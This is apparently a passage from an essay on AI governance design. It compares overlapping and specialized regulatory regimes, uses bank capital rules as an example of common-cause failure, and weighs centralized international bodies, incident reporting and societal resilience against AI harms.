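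The question matters in practice again because AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. If one language model writes all the versions, they may share its mistakes. Regulators who all use the same model to sort complaints could also share its mistakes.

### Banks under the same rules

Bank regulation may be a larger example of common-cause failure. The Basel Committee, which central bank governors founded in 1974, sets international standards for banks and has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*. Its 1988 accord set how much capital, or shareholders' money that can absorb losses, banks should hold.

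A bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to a business, but only $4 for a $100 home mortgage. Later rules required $1.60 for $100 of top-rated securities made from mortgages. With the same capital, a bank could therefore hold five times as much in these securities as in business loans. Banks in many countries had the same incentive to buy them, so when American house prices fell, the banks lost money at the same time.

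The legal scholar Roberta Romano argues in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* that regulatory error of this kind contributed to the global financial crisis by encouraging banks everywhere to follow similar strategies. The Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015) describes a lecture in which Romano made the same case. Romano would keep the Basel system but let countries depart from it, while other regulators review each departure and monitor its effects.

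Levinson (2010), another critic of Basel, wrote in *Faulty Basel* that international agreements had done little to protect against the crisis, which is a weaker charge than helping to cause it. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, thought the next version, Basel III, was making important steps toward safety but ignored the lack of diversity among banks. They observed that the largest banks now operated in the same global markets and did similar things. Banks might have become somewhat alike even without shared capital rules.

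Romano's argument also has good replies. Countries adopted common rules partly because a country with looser requirements gives its own banks an advantage, which tempts others to loosen theirs. Canada's large banks all survived the crisis while following Basel, though Canada had added a stricter limit on borrowing. This supports letting countries vary their rules above a shared minimum.

The United States had several bank regulators, and this variety did not always help. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status so that the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency, would supervise it. Two other lenders under that office, IndyMac and Washington Mutual, failed in 2008, and Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010.

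The protection that several regulatory regimes provide depends on whether they all apply or a company can choose among them. Suppose three independent regimes miss a harm with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. If all three apply, the probability that they all miss it is 0.008. If the company can choose one and picks the weakest, the probability that the harm is missed is 0.4.

### The costs of overlap

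Choosing a lenient authority is a form of forum shopping. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich countries moved intellectual property negotiations from one international body to another, over the protests of developing countries, until the talks reached the World Trade Organization (WTO). But activists can also switch forums, as campaigners against landmines did when they left a stalled forum and won a treaty elsewhere.

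Overlapping safeguards also add paperwork. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the many parallel efforts to manage AI risk could duplicate work and cause confusion about which rules apply where. Small companies may be unable to hire the compliance departments that their large competitors can. Advocacy groups also have to attend more meetings in more places. Cihon and colleagues worry that this could exclude many of these groups, which are often the ones that raise neglected harms.

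Duties under different laws can conflict. From 1987 an international treaty to protect the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which created a problem for climate policy because they are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to agree on an amendment. In AI law, a company that wants to test a hiring program for racial bias may need to know applicants' race, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such data, so the AI Act includes an exception. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) traces some of the contradictions in AI law to lawmakers treating AI as a product in one law and as a platform or infrastructure in another.

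When several bodies share a task, it can become unclear who is responsible for it. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* describes a dispute from the early 1940s in which the political scientist Herman Finer argued that democratic government needs clear lines of command. If three agencies could each have investigated a chatbot and none did, each can blame the others.

Each agency may also become less careful because the others exist. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objects that earlier work treated agencies' behavior as fixed, when they may compete or leave the work to one another. Suppose each of the three independent regimes in the example became less careful and missed 40 percent of harms instead of 20. All three would then miss 64 harms in 1,000, about the same as with the shared blind spot. If each missed 60 percent, all three would miss 216, slightly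 more than the 200 a single careful regime would miss.

Finally, expertise is scarce, as the small size of the AI Office's evaluation unit suggests. Every extra regulator needs some of the same machine learning specialists, and AI companies also want them and can pay more. Splitting one competent team of 30 into three teams of 10 might leave no team able to examine an advanced model properly.

### The argument for specialization

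One reason to prefer specialized frameworks is that expertise is scarce. A team that studies only biological weapons can learn more about them than a team that also has to assess loan decisions, and a policy that can stop a release is easier to apply if it covers only a few risks. On this view, OpenAI's narrow framework and the EU code's short list are sound as long as other laws and bodies cover the other risks.

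Covering more harms should usually come before covering the same harm twice. Published AI risk frameworks cover an average of eight out of 24 kinds of risk. If three such frameworks divided the list evenly, they would cover every kind once, but if all three covered the same eight, 16 would be left uncovered. Suppose harms fall evenly across the 24 kinds and each framework misses 20 percent of the harms it covers. The three that divide the list would then miss 200 in 1,000 harms, while the three that overlap would miss about 669, nearly all of them in the 16 uncovered kinds.

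But missing one harm in five is tolerable only if people can repair the damage. Overlap makes most sense for very severe or irreversible harms, where a company's own tests, a government institute and controls on dangerous materials can each provide a separate chance to prevent disaster. For a mistaken but reversible loan decision, one competent regulator and an easy appeal may be enough.

Specialization also works only while the other regime exists, applies to the conduct and has enough power and information to act. When the British institute stopped working on bias, the equality regulator kept its powers but did not gain early access to models. The EU code relied partly on duties for high-risk uses that lawmakers have since postponed. In the United States, federal preemption could remove several state regimes at once. A framework's claim that another regime covers a harm can therefore become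 false within a year. Drafters could reduce this risk by naming the regime they rely on and reviewing their own list of harms whenever that regime weakens.

Some harms can also be missed because they span several specialties. Dependence on a companion chatbot concerns consumer protection, mental health and product safety, so officials in each area can reasonably think it is another's responsibility. Giving regulators slightly overlapping responsibilities in such cases would probably do more good than adding a third regulator for a harm that two already cover well.

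### One international body or many

Cihon and colleagues asked whether the world needs a single organization to govern AI. They looked at the history of trade, environmental and other treaties and found advantages to both centralized and decentralized governance. A central body can coordinate policy, avoid duplicated work and exert more influence, but it is slow to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, and AI changes much faster than that.

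A central body can also be brittle, because lobbyists need to win over only one institution, and if it fails, everything it covers fails with it. Cihon and colleagues point out that a decentralized system would fail in the same way only if all its parts broke down, or failed to innovate, at once. This is less likely if the parts fail for different reasons. Cihon and colleagues also acknowledge that powerful actors can send representatives to every forum, so one industry could influence many bodies.

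Their account of the WTO includes an example of crowding out from outside AI. Its rules became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties censored themselves, avoiding trade measures for fear of a conflict even though no one had banned such measures. This resembles the nondecisions that Bachrach and Baratz described, and shows how a dominant framework can limit what people working under other frameworks propose.

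Cihon and colleagues conclude that the details of an institution matter more than whether it is centralized. A well-designed body that covers a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". In the meantime, they suggest monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, coordinate their work and fill gaps. Cihon, Maas and Kemp weigh the same considerations in a later paper, *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020).

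Governments have not created a unified body since. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered some fragmentation inevitable, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* describes 2025 as the year the debate turned from global coherence toward fragmented regulation. The practical choice is therefore mostly how to arrange many regimes. Fragmentation alone does not provide useful variety, because a dozen countries can all copy the same list.

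### Designs for catching unlisted harms

Suppose that a popular tutoring chatbot gives children such complete help that many of them take longer to learn to read. No threshold or list of banned uses covers this harm, and the damage appears gradually. Someone might notice and respond in several ways.

One safeguard is to require companies to search for harms that are not on their lists, as the EU code does. The chatbot's maker can see how children use it but doesn't have their reading scores and has little commercial reason to ask for them. Companies may be poor at such searches, according to an essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who argued that corporate routines can filter out "the very information about risk and change that regulation seeks to identify". The essay recommends bringing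 in outsiders with relevant expertise, who in this case might be reading teachers. There is little public evidence on how well such open-ended duties work, including the EU code's.

Incident reporting gives outsiders a more direct role. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports of a wide range of harms, from scams to biased decisions, while California's SB 53 requires reports only of serious safety incidents involving frontier models. A teacher could report the tutoring chatbot to an open database, but slow reading is harder to recognize as an incident than a car crash is, so someone would have to notice a pattern across many weak reports.

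*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) compares 480 incidents selected from the database, dating from 2020 to 2026, with provisions of the AI Act, EU privacy law and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It classifies 47 of them, or 9.8 percent, as violating at least two of the three frameworks, and concludes that having several frameworks is not a safety net "by default".

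That conclusion is reasonable, but the study is weak evidence for it. Software searched incident reports for keywords, such as those about recalls or investigations, so a safeguard could count as absent because journalists did not mention it. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses did not yet apply, and NIST's framework is voluntary. Mumtaz and colleagues also found much better compliance with the AI Act when a company's own monitoring had detected the problem, but much of that result follows from their definitions, because they used the method of detection to judge whether monitoring existed.

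Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases brought 456 of the 480 incidents to light, while companies' own monitoring detected only 24. A public database will miss many problems that companies find and fix privately, so the true imbalance is probably smaller. Still, a system that relied only on companies' reports would have missed many of these cases. The database cannot make anyone act on a report, so it needs to work alongside regulators who can.

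Separate regulators for each sector have that power. An education authority already measures whether children can read, so it might notice falling scores even if it had never heard of the chatbot. Its evidence therefore differs from an AI company's. But it might blame the fall on phones or staff shortages, and it may lack the expertise to examine the model.

In finance, *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) argues that a single regulatory layer creates a point of failure and makes weaknesses more likely to coincide. It proposes several regulators and independent auditors with different methods, but this design has not been shown to prevent failures. The regulators' response to Grok is better evidence that agencies with different powers can act when a specialized AI law does not. However, Grok's images were public and shocking, so the case is weaker evidence of how such agencies handle slow or hidden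 harms.

### Resilience

Narayanan and another computer scientist, Sayash Kapoor, favor preparing society to withstand harm from any AI system. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. A summary in a piece from Austin ML Journal Club, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), divides their policies into four groups: those that protect democratic institutions and civil society, those that build the technical and policy skills defenders need, those that would help however AI develops, and those that assume AI remains under human control.

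Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous models out of most people's hands. They call nonproliferation brittle because it "relies on a single chokepoint". If someone finds a cheaper way to train a capable model, or releases one for anyone to download, that chokepoint fails. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise argues that limits on AI capabilities become less feasible over time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out massively harmful attacks, but also rejects strict nonproliferation as the answer.

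Kapoor and Narayanan propose that experts use AI to look for security weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and that governments pay people who report flaws. To reduce the risk of biological attacks, they suggest that suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders and that authorities track access to dangerous materials.

DNA screening adds variety to AI companies' safety tests because it checks orders rather than models. A company's tests might fail to reveal that its model can help make a pathogen, but a DNA supplier could still refuse the order. The supplier could also refuse a buyer who had used a different model or none. However, if the company and the supplier both rely on the same list of known pathogens, a new pathogen could get past both.

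The main evidence for resilience comes from earlier technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that society dealt with computer worms through better software, testing and repairs, without restricting access to computers. They also note that tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and that defenders benefited from having them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites pedestrian deaths in Britain, which fell partly because of speed limits, showing that adaptation can include restrictions. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* argues that countries prepared for recurring AI accidents could gain an advantage, but it illustrates this claim with four scenarios rather than testing it.

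These precedents may not hold for AI. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying, thinks AI is different because its dangers can surprise even its developers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, since teenagers could bring down major websites, and that poorly defended institutions now face real risk. Resilience also works only if people survive the first failure and can learn from it, which those who fear extinction doubt. And it suits some ordinary harms better than others. A hospital can repair its software, but a job applicant can do little to protect herself against a biased program she never sees.

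The largest practical obstacle, as with any design that has many participants, is getting them all to act. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs polycentric governance and that the US government is bad at it. Restrictions on a few AI companies are easier to impose because the executive branch can act alone. Agencies, legislators, hospitals and local governments would all have to spend money on resilience, often to prevent harms that never make the news.

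In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a nonprofit research organization called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They favor "a broad portfolio of defenses", with aligning AI models as only one part, and call resilience the most neglected part. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their case does not depend on progress stopping. The organization plans to measure specific benefits and harms and propose ways to strengthen institutions, but it has only just begun.

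For the children with the tutoring chatbot, resilience would mean schools that test reading regularly and have teachers with time to help those who fall behind. Such schools could start helping before anyone knew whether the chatbot was to blame. But stopping the chatbot's maker from selling it to other families would still require a regulator with the power to act.
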